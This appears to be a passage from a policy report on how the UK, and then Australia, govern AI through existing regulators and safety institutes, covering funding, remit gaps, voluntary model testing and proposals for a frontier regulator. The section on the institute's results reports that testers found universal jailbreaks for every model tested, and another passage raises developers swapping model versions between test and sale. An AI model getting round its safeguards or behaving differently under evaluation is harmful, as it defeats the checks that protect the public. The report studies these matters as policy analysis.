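The EHRC was blunter. Smulian's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks* reported that the commission had received no extra money to apply the principles and had no plans to write dedicated guidance on them. This undermined one of DSIT's examples. The white paper had described a hypothetical recruitment company, whose software shortlists job applicants and might discriminate, relying on joint guidance from the ICO, the EHRC and the inspectorate that oversees employment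 agencies. A year later, the EHRC, the regulator with the most to contribute on discrimination, said it could not afford to go much beyond its existing work.

The strategies let Parliament and the public compare regulators' preparations for the first time. DSIT had asked each regulator to assess whether its abilities met its needs. Several admitted that they fell short, but publishing these shortfalls did not oblige anyone to fix them.

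### The 2026 letter and the replies

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept AI with existing regulators. It had promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by early 2026. Its interest in regulators was mainly economic. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for ministers in January 2025, recommended funding regulators to improve their AI skills and making them report each year on how they had supported growth through AI. He suggested that if regulators proved too cautious, the government could empower a central body with a higher tolerance for risk to promote innovation. Other supporters of a central AI body thought the existing regulators did too little.

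On the plan's first anniversary, in January 2026, the government said it had completed three-quarters of the 50 recommendations. MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the completed recommendations included those on regulators' expertise. In its progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government said it wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country.

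The same day, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to 19 regulators. Kendall and Kyle (2026), in *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, asked each to publish a plan by May 2026 and suggested what to put in it:

- guidance on how existing rules apply to AI;
- approval processes that can handle products that change after approval;
- ways to make anonymised or synthetic data available to developers;
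- sandboxes, which let companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

The regulators would then report every year on the innovation and growth they had enabled. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the plans should have "clear, ambitious goals" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The item on changing products addresses a real weakness. An approval process built for scalpels and pacemakers is poorly suited to the triage assistant, which can become less reliable when its developer updates the underlying model. But ministers' priorities had changed since 2024. Kendall and Kyle wrote that public confidence in safety mattered for adoption, but they did not mention the five principles, ask regulators to describe the risks in their fields, or ask whether they had enough staff. Ministers are more likely to learn from an annual report on growth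 that a regulator is slowing companies down than that it has overlooked a danger.

The choice of regulators also changed. *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* (2026), from DSIT and the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), adds nine bodies that had not published strategies in 2024, including the Care Quality Commission, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office of Rail and Road (ORR). It omits Ofcom, the EHRC and the nuclear regulator, which had all published strategies in 2024. The government said it had chosen sectors where AI had the most potential. That is a sensible way to choose regulators for a growth plan, but it left out Ofcom and the EHRC, which deal most directly with harmful chatbots and discrimination respectively.

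The Bank of England answered first, in a letter to the Chancellor on 1 April from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, and Sam Woods, who headed the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's arm for supervising banks and insurers. They said that the Bank had focused on AI for several years and that responsible adoption could support its statutory objectives. Their plans for 2026 included making AI a priority in supervision, repeating a two-yearly survey of how financial firms use it, and publishing a report from a consortium on AI, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

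On 29 May, the ICO reported progress on the AI and biometrics strategy it had adopted a year earlier and set out its plans for the next 12 months (ICO, 2026). ORR (2026) set out how the rail and roads regulator would give companies more clarity within its existing legal framework.

The letter seems to have had more effect on a regulator like the ORR, which had changed nothing for AI by 2023, than on the Bank or the ICO, which mostly reported work already under way. DSIT's reliance on persuasion worked to the extent that all three wrote plans without needing new powers or a new duty. It is harder to judge whether the plans make AI safer, because the government did not ask for evidence of that.

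### Uses that nobody regularly checks

In July 2023, soon after the white paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined the design, drawing on a legal analysis it commissioned from AWO, a law firm specialising in data rights. The institute concluded that regulators covered large parts of the economy only partly or not at all, so it was unclear who would apply the principles there. These parts included recruitment and employment, and central government activities such as running benefits and detecting tax fraud. Several bodies oversaw schools and police forces, but unevenly. AWO found that laws that apply in every sector, such as data protection and equality law, often failed to protect people or give them a workable route to redress.

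Existing regulators partly cover these uses. In recruitment, for example, the ICO and the EHRC can both act against an employer whose software treats applicants unlawfully. The ICO has also audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools. Its 2024 strategy included a plan to report on its dealings with them, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, and it published the audit results that November. Some tools had let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others had guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations to the suppliers.

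Recruitment has no body that routinely checks employers' systems in the way the MHRA checks devices or the FCA supervises lenders. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain, and the ICO and EHRC also have the rest of the economy to watch. DSIT responded by publishing guidance for employers in 2024, but it was voluntary, so it mainly helps those who already want to do the right thing.

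The government's own use of AI is the more awkward gap, because ministers would have to regulate themselves. In February 2026 Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a campaign by the tax authority, HMRC, against people it believed had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of cases, she said, they had not left for good. Some had flown out and come home across the Irish land border, so the records showed no return. The problem was more with the data than the software, but it would have done less harm if somebody outside HMRC had been responsible for testing the system first. Stephenson thought that social security might need additional regulation or support.

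Policing has a similar problem. British police first used live facial recognition in 2016, and ten years later, she said, the government was only starting to look at regulating it. A Home Office report had found that the algorithm used to search the police national database produced false matches for black women at rates of up to 9.9%.

DSIT responded in 2024 by requiring central government departments to publish a standard record of the algorithms they use in decisions, and it planned to extend the requirement to the rest of the public sector. It also promised to review gaps in regulators' remits. Published records help journalists and campaigners, but a parent whose benefit has stopped needs someone who can make the department resume payments.

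Some regulatory gaps are deliberate. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that he knew of no UK body regulating misinformation that is legal but harmful to adults. Parliament had considered including such content in the Online Safety Act and decided against it. A central team could list this as an uncovered risk, but ministers could fairly reply that Parliament chose not to cover it.

The lack of legal force weakens the redress principle most. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, did not recognise his. He had no clear way to complain short of going to court, which he could afford only because the EHRC supported his case. The white paper had said that the principles would not create new rights or routes to redress. DSIT later replied that regulators were already applying the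 redress principle, which includes making existing routes clearer, and that it was still studying liability. A clearer explanation of how to sue would have been of limited use to someone in the driver's position.

### One principle, several regulators

Even where several regulators cover a use of AI, they may read the same principle differently. Fairness is the best example, because each regulator takes the meaning of fairness from a different statute. In an invented example, a car insurer's model predicts that 10% of drivers in one district will make a claim in a year, and 7% in another. The average claim is £3,000, so the expected cost per driver is £300 in the first district and £210 in the second. The insurer adds 20% and charges £360 and £252.

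The FCA requires a price to be reasonable for what the customer gets. Every driver pays 1.2 times the expected cost of their claims, so the prices look fair by that standard.

The EHRC would look at groups. Suppose that 60% of drivers from an ethnic minority live in the dearer district, compared with 20% of other drivers. The average premiums are then:

Minority drivers: 0.6 × £360 + 0.4 × £252 = £316.80

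Other drivers: 0.2 × £360 + 0.8 × £252 = £273.60

Minority drivers pay about £43 more on average, although the model never used their ethnicity. Under the Equality Act, a practice that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The insurer would argue that accurate pricing is such an aim. It might be right, but it would have to make that case, and the FCA's test alone would not have raised the question.

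The ICO would ask whether customers could reasonably expect the insurer to use their data in this way, and whether it held more data than it needed. Limiting the data makes the EHRC's question harder to answer, because the insurer cannot calculate the £43 without knowing or estimating its customers' ethnicity. William Malcolm of the ICO acknowledged at the hearing that minimising data can sometimes create more bias. DSIT had also noticed this tension in 2023, and left regulators to use their judgement.

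DSIT expected some variation between regulators and thought it healthy, because fairness means different things in lending and broadcasting. Where a fairness question fell within several regulators' remits, it expected them to make joint guidance a priority. Its central team would help to resolve differences that had "a significant impact on innovation", a test that might not cover a contradiction that left drivers worse off without confusing insurers.

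A single AI regulator would still have to weigh accurate prices, equal treatment and privacy against each other under the same three statutes, but it could give the insurer one answer. Joint guidance can do the same if all three regulators have time to write it, though the EHRC said in 2024 that it didn't have the time.

### Money and staff

The £10 million looked small from the start. Divided equally among the 13 regulators that published strategies, it would have given each about £770,000, enough to employ seven or eight specialists for one year if each cost £100,000. The government was building expertise much faster at the centre than in the regulators that were supposed to apply its policy. DSIT had increased its AI staff, including those at the new UK institute, from about 20 in February 2023 to more than 160 by the end of that year, and planned to pass 270 in 2024.

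The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reached a similar conclusion in its May 2024 report on the governance of AI. It called the £10 million clearly insufficient, wanted the next government to agree further support with the regulators, and suggested a levy on industry. The committee accepted the sector-led approach for the time being, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if the approach left gaps. techUK, which had no obvious interest in stronger regulators, also thought the money would suit individual projects but do little for regulators' everyday work. It suggested that regulators share experts and computing power.

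In 2023, DSIT asked about a pooled team of experts. The calculation in the previous section suggests that pooling makes most sense for testing that every regulator would otherwise repeat. It helps less with the MHRA's shortage, because the agency needs people who understand both AI and medical devices and can review particular products.

Regulators still had unequal resources at the time of the February 2026 hearing. Breeze said that keeping up with AI was a challenge, but that Ofcom had the resources to meet it, with around 100 technology experts. Stephenson said that the EHRC's frozen budget amounted to a 35% cut over ten years, while its duties had grown to include reporting on the gender pay gap. The EHRC expected a small cost-of-living rise in the next financial year. Much of the difference arises because Ofcom, the FCA and the ICO charge fees to organisations they oversee, while the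 EHRC depends on a government grant. The Commons committee's levy would have made AI companies pay in a similar way.

Replying to Clifford's plan in early 2025, the Labour government said it would talk to regulators about their future needs before its next spending review. Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC never had that conversation.

### Powers

Money would not have solved every problem that regulators described. Malcolm and Stephenson both said they had strong legal powers to investigate and act once something went wrong, and Stephenson thought that on discrimination a lack of capacity was a bigger problem than a lack of powers. But neither can block a new AI product before its release.

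DSIT had argued in 2023 that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk instead of intervening in every case. That is reasonable for most AI products, and the riskier medical devices already need approval. It works less well when one fault can spread through thousands of products, as DSIT had largely conceded by February 2024. It gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built the tool on a foreign developer's model trained on biased employment records. If a well-qualified applicant is rejected and claims discrimination, the law will usually hold the accountancy firm liable, occasionally the tool's maker, and rarely the developer whose model caused the bias.

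DSIT accepted that the most capable general-purpose models did not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against their developers. It expected that governments would eventually have to impose binding requirements on these few companies, and said it would legislate once it was confident that this was right. In the meantime it relied on the developers' voluntary commitments and on the UK institute, which had begun to test their models. DSIT planned to publish an update by the end of 2024, but the government lost the election before then.

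## Safety institutes are created without enforcement powers, 2023 to 2025

When DSIT conceded in February 2024 that the most capable models fitted no regulator's remit, it was relying on a UK AI Safety Institute that was three months old. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023, mainly to build British capability in large AI models and encourage their use. In May, leading researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. In June, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), Sunak announced an international safety summit. He also turned the taskforce towards safety under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed an open letter calling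 for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November.

### Why ministers chose a research body

The UK institute was created without enforcement powers partly because the government knew very little about AI. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that DSIT employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. A regulator set up that summer would have had almost nobody to judge whether developers were complying with its rules. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

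Sunak gave a similar reason. He said developers should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate", because the government could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. But governments that wait until they understand a technology may find it too late to change it, a problem policy scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* described the new institutes as a straightforward way to address this dilemma, since they let governments learn about risks early.

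The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Most testing took place inside AI companies, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. DSIT also thought that only governments could test for some dangers, such as help with weapons, because the testers need secret knowledge.

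The institute would run evaluations, do its own safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers. DSIT hoped it could be a trusted intermediary, since competition law and trade secrets limit what developers can tell each other. The paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a release. DSIT defined evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties and said they would not be pass/fail tests.

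The government meant the institute to supply evidence from the start, but its original scope was wide. DSIT's early priorities included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, as well as privacy, biased outputs and discrimination, which matter to the ICO and the EHRC.

### Other governments follow

The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards but has no enforcement role. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the American government a power that Britain lacked, requiring developers of systems more advanced than any then existing to report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

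Japan, Singapore and Canada also set up institutes, and Australia did so later. According to a summary by Burges Salmon, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, found that the British, American and Japanese bodies were all technical government institutions with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The model is attractive partly because a minister can create a research body with a budget and an announcement but needs a statute to create a regulator.

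The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their testing, and they ran several joint tests that year. An international network of institutes met for the first time in November. It has since dropped "safety" from its name, as its two largest members did in 2025.

### New names and narrower remits

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK body the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

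People disagreed about how much the renaming of the UK institute changed. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, called it a significant change. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Ritchie and colleagues thought the institute's fundamental objectives had stayed the same and that ministers perhaps wanted to match the language of their American allies.

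Kyle was mostly right about the extreme risks. In a statement to Parliament ten days later, he warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025), and the institute still studies loss of control. But discrimination, one of its founding priorities, was largely dropped. The EHRC had the most to lose from this because it had no money to do the work itself.

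The United States went further in June 2025, when its institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that testing and guidance would continue, with more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

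The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its new tasks include comparing American systems with those of rival countries, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The centre, Britain's closest testing partner, therefore has a duty to oppose laws of the kind Labour promised for frontier developers.

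### How an institute tests a model

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised the UK pre-release access to their latest models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), access usually means sending prompts to a model over the internet and reading its answers, without seeing its training data. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper from a British think tank, noted that some evaluations may need deeper access, which is harder to keep secure.

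The institute then has to choose a danger and turn it into tasks. Whether a model could help a criminal attack a company is too vague to test, but testers can break the question into steps, such as finding a way into a network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The institute's tests concentrate on threats to national security partly because it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and government defence scientists.

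In *Our First Year*, Oliver Ilott and Jade Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, describe three ways of testing.

- Automated benchmarks put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers. They are quick but give only a first impression.
- Red-teaming puts an expert on the threat in front of the model for a detailed scenario.
- Human uplift studies resemble drug trials. Volunteers, often novices, attempt a potentially harmful task with or without the model's help, and researchers compare the results.

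If 4 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task using only a search engine and 11 of 20 complete it with the model, the uplift is 55% − 20% = 35 percentage points. The other methods also need a comparison. For its written tests, the AI Security Institute used people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

A model can also do badly because its testers gave it poor tools. The institute therefore writes software that lets a model run commands and correct its mistakes, as a capable attacker would. It has published Inspect, the platform it uses for its evaluations, which other governments and some developers also use.

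According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the institute shares its results first with developers, who may strengthen their safeguards before release, and tells national security officials and foreign partners about new dangers. techUK (2024) reported that the institute saw itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight" and that developers would still decide whether to release a system.

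The public sees much less, because the institute withholds sensitive findings and keeps details of its methods confidential, partly so that developers can't prepare a model for the test. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind had given for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests. When the institute has published no results for a model, people outside government often can't tell whether it tested that model.

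### Two years of results

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which brought together two years of work. By then it had tested more than 30 leading models, up from 16 a year earlier.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% by 2025, and one model had completed a task that would normally need up to ten years' experience. Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. Models outscored researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts with laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them.

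Safeguards had also improved, but not enough to stop a skilled attacker. The testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. That is a serious obstacle to a casual user but a minor one to an organised criminal group. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

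The institute's estimates went out of date quickly. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and models it tested that spring, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did better still, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Over a year, task length would multiply by about 2.8 at the first rate and by nearly six at the second. A regulator that planned its year around the earlier estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the later one.

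### What a test can tell a regulator

The government said that the Trends Report described what systems can do in controlled tests and did not assess real-world risk. Such results can still be useful to a regulator worried about attacks on its sector. If models can now do an apprentice hacker's work, the Bank of England can reasonably ask banks to prepare for more attacks, whichever model the attackers use. Ofcom can take the jailbreak results as evidence that it should not rely on a developer's safeguards alone.

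The results are much less useful for judging a product. The MHRA could learn from them that the model behind the triage assistant outscores biologists with doctorates and still not know whether the assistant ranks a patient with chest pain correctly. One reason is that misuse tests measure whether a model can do something at all, while triage tests measure how often the assistant fails. A model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten is alarming because an attacker can keep trying, but a triage assistant that is wrong one time in ten would be dangerously unreliable.

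Suppose the assistant ranks one patient in 100 too low. A hospital that sees 300 patients a day would have about three such errors daily. A tester who tried ten cases would have about a 90% chance of seeing no errors (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Finding out whether the errors fall more heavily on one ethnic group would take even more cases, with enough patients from each group.

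The hospital also uses a different system from the one the institute tested. The vendor has added its own instructions, the hospital supplies its own records, and nurses may trust the rankings too much or ignore them. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in May 2024 that nobody can measure safety in a model by itself. It added that small changes to a product can have unpredictable effects and even override a model's safety features, so a test of an early version may reveal little about the one that reaches the public. It also worried that developers might "bait-and-switch" by offering the safety institute one version and selling another.

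Hogarth agreed with much of this, writing the same month that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" but would come from its use in a particular context. The institute set up a programme on making society more resilient, but its own tests were still mostly of models.

### Access that depends on goodwill

In May 2024, months after the voluntary promises were made, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK institute the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI companies could not go through separate checks in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His complaint about duplication was fair, and joint British and American tests were one answer to it.

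Access then improved. Hogarth reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, and by November 2024 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute to test their most advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute ran large-scale tests as soon as it had a model and moved as quickly as a technology start-up. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

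The count of 30 models therefore shows that voluntary access can work for years. It doesn't reveal how often access failed, because the government doesn't publish how many models the institute asked for or how many it saw before release.

The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to the UK institute. This was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* reported that comparable American organisations did get access, and that the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only days earlier. Later that month, reports said the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until after an American review. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI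 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

Testing resumed in October. Asked about it, Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that the government's new security plans still included no regulatory powers or obligations on developers, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among the gaps in British oversight.

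A statutory power to require access to models would have helped more in 2024 than in September 2026. In 2024 the obstacle was that companies were slow to give the access they had promised, and a law could have forced them to choose between handing over the model and staying out of the British market. In 2026 the obstacle seems to have been at least partly the American government. If the American government forbids a company to share a model and the British government demands it, the company will probably obey the American government and delay its British launch.

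The British market has nearly 70 million people, which gives ministers some leverage. But the Tony Blair Institute pointed out that slowing a model's release only in the UK would do little for safety when most development happens elsewhere. It would also make British hospitals and banks wait for tools that their foreign competitors already had. Such delays might be justified for the few models that could do severe damage, but they are a reason not to demand access to every new version.

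### Tests in context, backed by law

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main proposal in 2024 was for the UK institute and sector regulators to test AI products together in the places where people use them. It suggested starting with systems the government was piloting, such as Red Box, an assistant for officials, and studying their effects on the people who operate them. For the triage assistant, the MHRA might define what counts as a dangerous ranking, the hospital might supply realistic cases, and the UK institute might design the test and check whether a model update changed the results.

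Field-specific tests would fill the gap between testing a model and judging a product. They would also be expensive, because most of the work would apply to only one field, and pooling saves least on such work. The institute would probably do better to help regulators design these tests than to run them all itself.

The Ada Lovelace Institute also wanted Parliament to give the UK safety institute and regulators powers to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block the release of unsafe models or products. It compared the existing arrangement to testing medicines only against standards set by their manufacturer. It argued that evaluations are "meaningless" without such powers, which goes too far. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and a developer usually wants to fix a hole in its safeguards once it knows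 about it. Voluntary testing fails when the fix would be costly or the launch is urgent, which is when the public most needs testing to work.

By August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute had restated its argument as questions for a future AI bill, including who decides what "safe" means and what intervention powers regulators would have, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

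### Should the institute become a regulator?

Labour planned to give the institute a statutory footing, so that an Act of Parliament would establish it and set out its job. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan in November 2024 because it would bring "power and independence" and show developers how to work with the institute. A body can have a statutory footing without being a regulator. The National Data Guardian, for example, is a statutory body that advises on the use of health data in England and leaves enforcement to the ICO.

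In September 2024 a Tony Blair Institute paper proposed making the UK AI Safety Institute independent of ministers. The safety institute would develop test standards, share information with sector regulators, and report publicly on whether developers kept their safety promises. Existing regulators would enforce the rules, and ministers could impose penalties based on the safety institute's evidence until Parliament decided whether to create a regulator for frontier AI. The paper listed staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among its contributors, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

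*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes making the institute the regulator. The proposal would require licences to train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, to operate data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second, and to build applications on licensed models. A board could order a model or application to be shut down, and the law would ban some capabilities, including surpassing human intelligence in general tasks.

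These thresholds would catch many organisations that are not frontier developers. A data centre just above the limit would take 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train one model large enough to need a training licence. The triage assistant's vendor would also need an application licence, although approval would be automatic if the vendor had not made the model significantly more capable.

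Ritchie and colleagues, writing in July 2025, preferred a separate frontier regulator. It would require developers to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, customers and users. These rules would be principles, which companies could choose how to meet. Ritchie and colleagues suggested covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or those within a factor of ten of the largest at the time. The institute would stay in government as a source of expertise, as the National Cyber Security Centre does for cybersecurity.

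The main argument for keeping the safety institute out of enforcement is that it relies on companies' trust. The Tony Blair Institute thought that companies cooperate with the safety institute because of its technical reputation, and that regulatory powers would undermine this. There is some evidence that companies value such bodies, since dozens of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, urged Congress to keep the American institute.

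Separating the institute from the enforcer protects companies' trust less than it seems to. If ministers can fine a company on the institute's evidence, or a frontier regulator can act on its findings, the company's lawyers will be careful about what they show the institute. Separation protects trust fully only if the institute can keep some of what it learns from the enforcer, and the enforcer might then miss something important. A legal duty to give access would make trust less necessary, though companies might then provide only what the law required and stop offering informal help.

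The institute's independence is already in doubt because it belongs to DSIT, which also promotes AI. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services. Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser and used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Her experience is probably a large part of why the institute is good at its job, and her advisory role gets its findings to the top of government quickly. But her government role and OpenAI background also make it harder to present those findings as independent of ministers and companies.

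The Tony Blair Institute dealt most directly with independence. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which ministers had intended to make independent but never did, and which was less effective as a result. ControlAI calls the regulator it proposes independent but would place it under DSIT. Ritchie and colleagues would make the regulator independent and leave the institute inside government, which protects the regulator's decisions better than the evidence behind them.

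Conflict of roles seems a better reason than trust for keeping safety institutes separate from regulators. A body that helps a developer repair its safeguards and then licenses the model is partly judging its own work, and it has a reason to defend the licence if the model later causes harm. The two jobs also need different tests. Researchers change their tests every few months and keep parts of them secret so that developers can't prepare for them. A regulator, however, would have to explain its test in court if a company challenged the loss of its licence, and show that it had applied the same test to everyone.

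Combining the jobs has advantages, as the 1983 American committee on risk assessment recognised, and bank supervisors already advise and punish the same firms. Still, a separate frontier regulator that could compel access on the institute's behalf looks like the best of the three designs, provided it could also tell the institute which questions it needed answered. It would need its own technical staff to understand the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute put the cost of an established safety regulator at more than £100 million a year, and suggested that the industry pay through fees or a levy.

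## Australia, India and others choose existing law plus an institute, 2024 to mid-2026

Australia considered creating an AI regulator before settling on much the same design as Britain. In September 2024 its industry department asked the public whether Parliament should pass an economy-wide AI act, enforced by an independent regulator. By December 2025 ministers had dropped the idea, left AI to existing regulators and promised a safety institute.

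### Ten guardrails and three ways to enforce them

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the consultation with *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), when Ed Husic was industry minister. The paper called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department thought that most Australian laws applied to organisations that deploy AI and few to its developers, and that regulators mostly acted after harm had happened. Duties and penalties also varied between regulators. DSIT had noticed similar problems in Britain and responded with principles, but the Australian department wanted legal duties.

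It proposed ten "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Under them, developers and deployers would have to:

- make someone accountable, manage risks and look after the quality of their data;
- test systems before release and monitor them afterwards;
- make sure that a person can understand a system's output and step in;
- tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, and let them challenge the result;
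- share information with other companies in the supply chain and keep records for regulators;
- pass a conformity assessment, which is a check against the other guardrails, before release and after any major change.

The proposal would treat general-purpose models above a technical threshold, which the department had not yet set, as high-risk whatever their use. It would also require anyone training a large, advanced model that might develop dangerous capabilities to tell the government, as President Biden's 2023 order did in the United States.

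The department offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. Each would have affected a product such as the triage assistant differently. In Australia, that product would come under the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the medicines and devices regulator.

Under the first option, each regulator would write the guardrails into its own rules. The department compared this to the British approach. The TGA could do it fairly easily, because it already controls medical devices before sale. A regulator without that power could not check anything before release, and one short of money or skills might not try.

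The second option was a framework law that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails for all fields. It would apply to a field only after Parliament amended that field's own law to refer to it. Regulators would then use the same definitions, but the TGA would still have no authority over the company that built the underlying model.

The third option was an AI act, enforced by either a new regulator or an existing one with wider powers. Sector laws would take precedence wherever they already met the standard, so the assistant's vendor would still answer to the TGA while the model's developer answered to the AI regulator. This would have closed the gap in Britain shown by the triage example. The department listed the drawbacks as duplication, more coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to set up the regulator.

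The consultation lasted a month, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Australian Human Rights Commission supported an AI act but called it "neither a panacea nor a timely solution", and wanted quicker action on specific problems such as facial recognition.

The department had modelled its AI act on a Canadian bill, which left medical devices to their existing regulator. That bill lapsed in January 2025, when Canada's Parliament was prorogued ahead of an election. After Australia's election in May, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dropped Husic from the ministry and gave the industry portfolio to Tim Ayres.

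### The Productivity Commission's case for waiting

The strongest argument against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the Australian government on economic policy. In December 2024, the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, had asked it how to raise productivity, which had been growing slowly for years. Its interim report in mid-2025 recommended pausing work on the guardrails. The final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), reached the Treasurer on 10 December, eight days after ministers published their plan.

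The commission wanted each agency to carry out a "gap analysis" before anyone wrote a general AI law. An agency would ask how people use AI in its field, whether AI makes serious harm more likely than it would otherwise be, and whether existing law deals with that harm. If not, the government should first try to amend the law or enforce it better, and then consider a technology-neutral law, which applies whatever tool someone uses. Rules specific to AI would be a last resort. The commission expected to find four kinds of gap:

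- AI creates a new harm or makes a rare one common. Sexual deepfakes used to be costly to make. A 2024 law made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake.
- A law covers the harm but may not cover AI. The Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law might need changing to fit AI supply chains.
- A law applies to AI, but AI makes breaking it much easier, as with fraud. The government could spend more on enforcement or raise the penalties.
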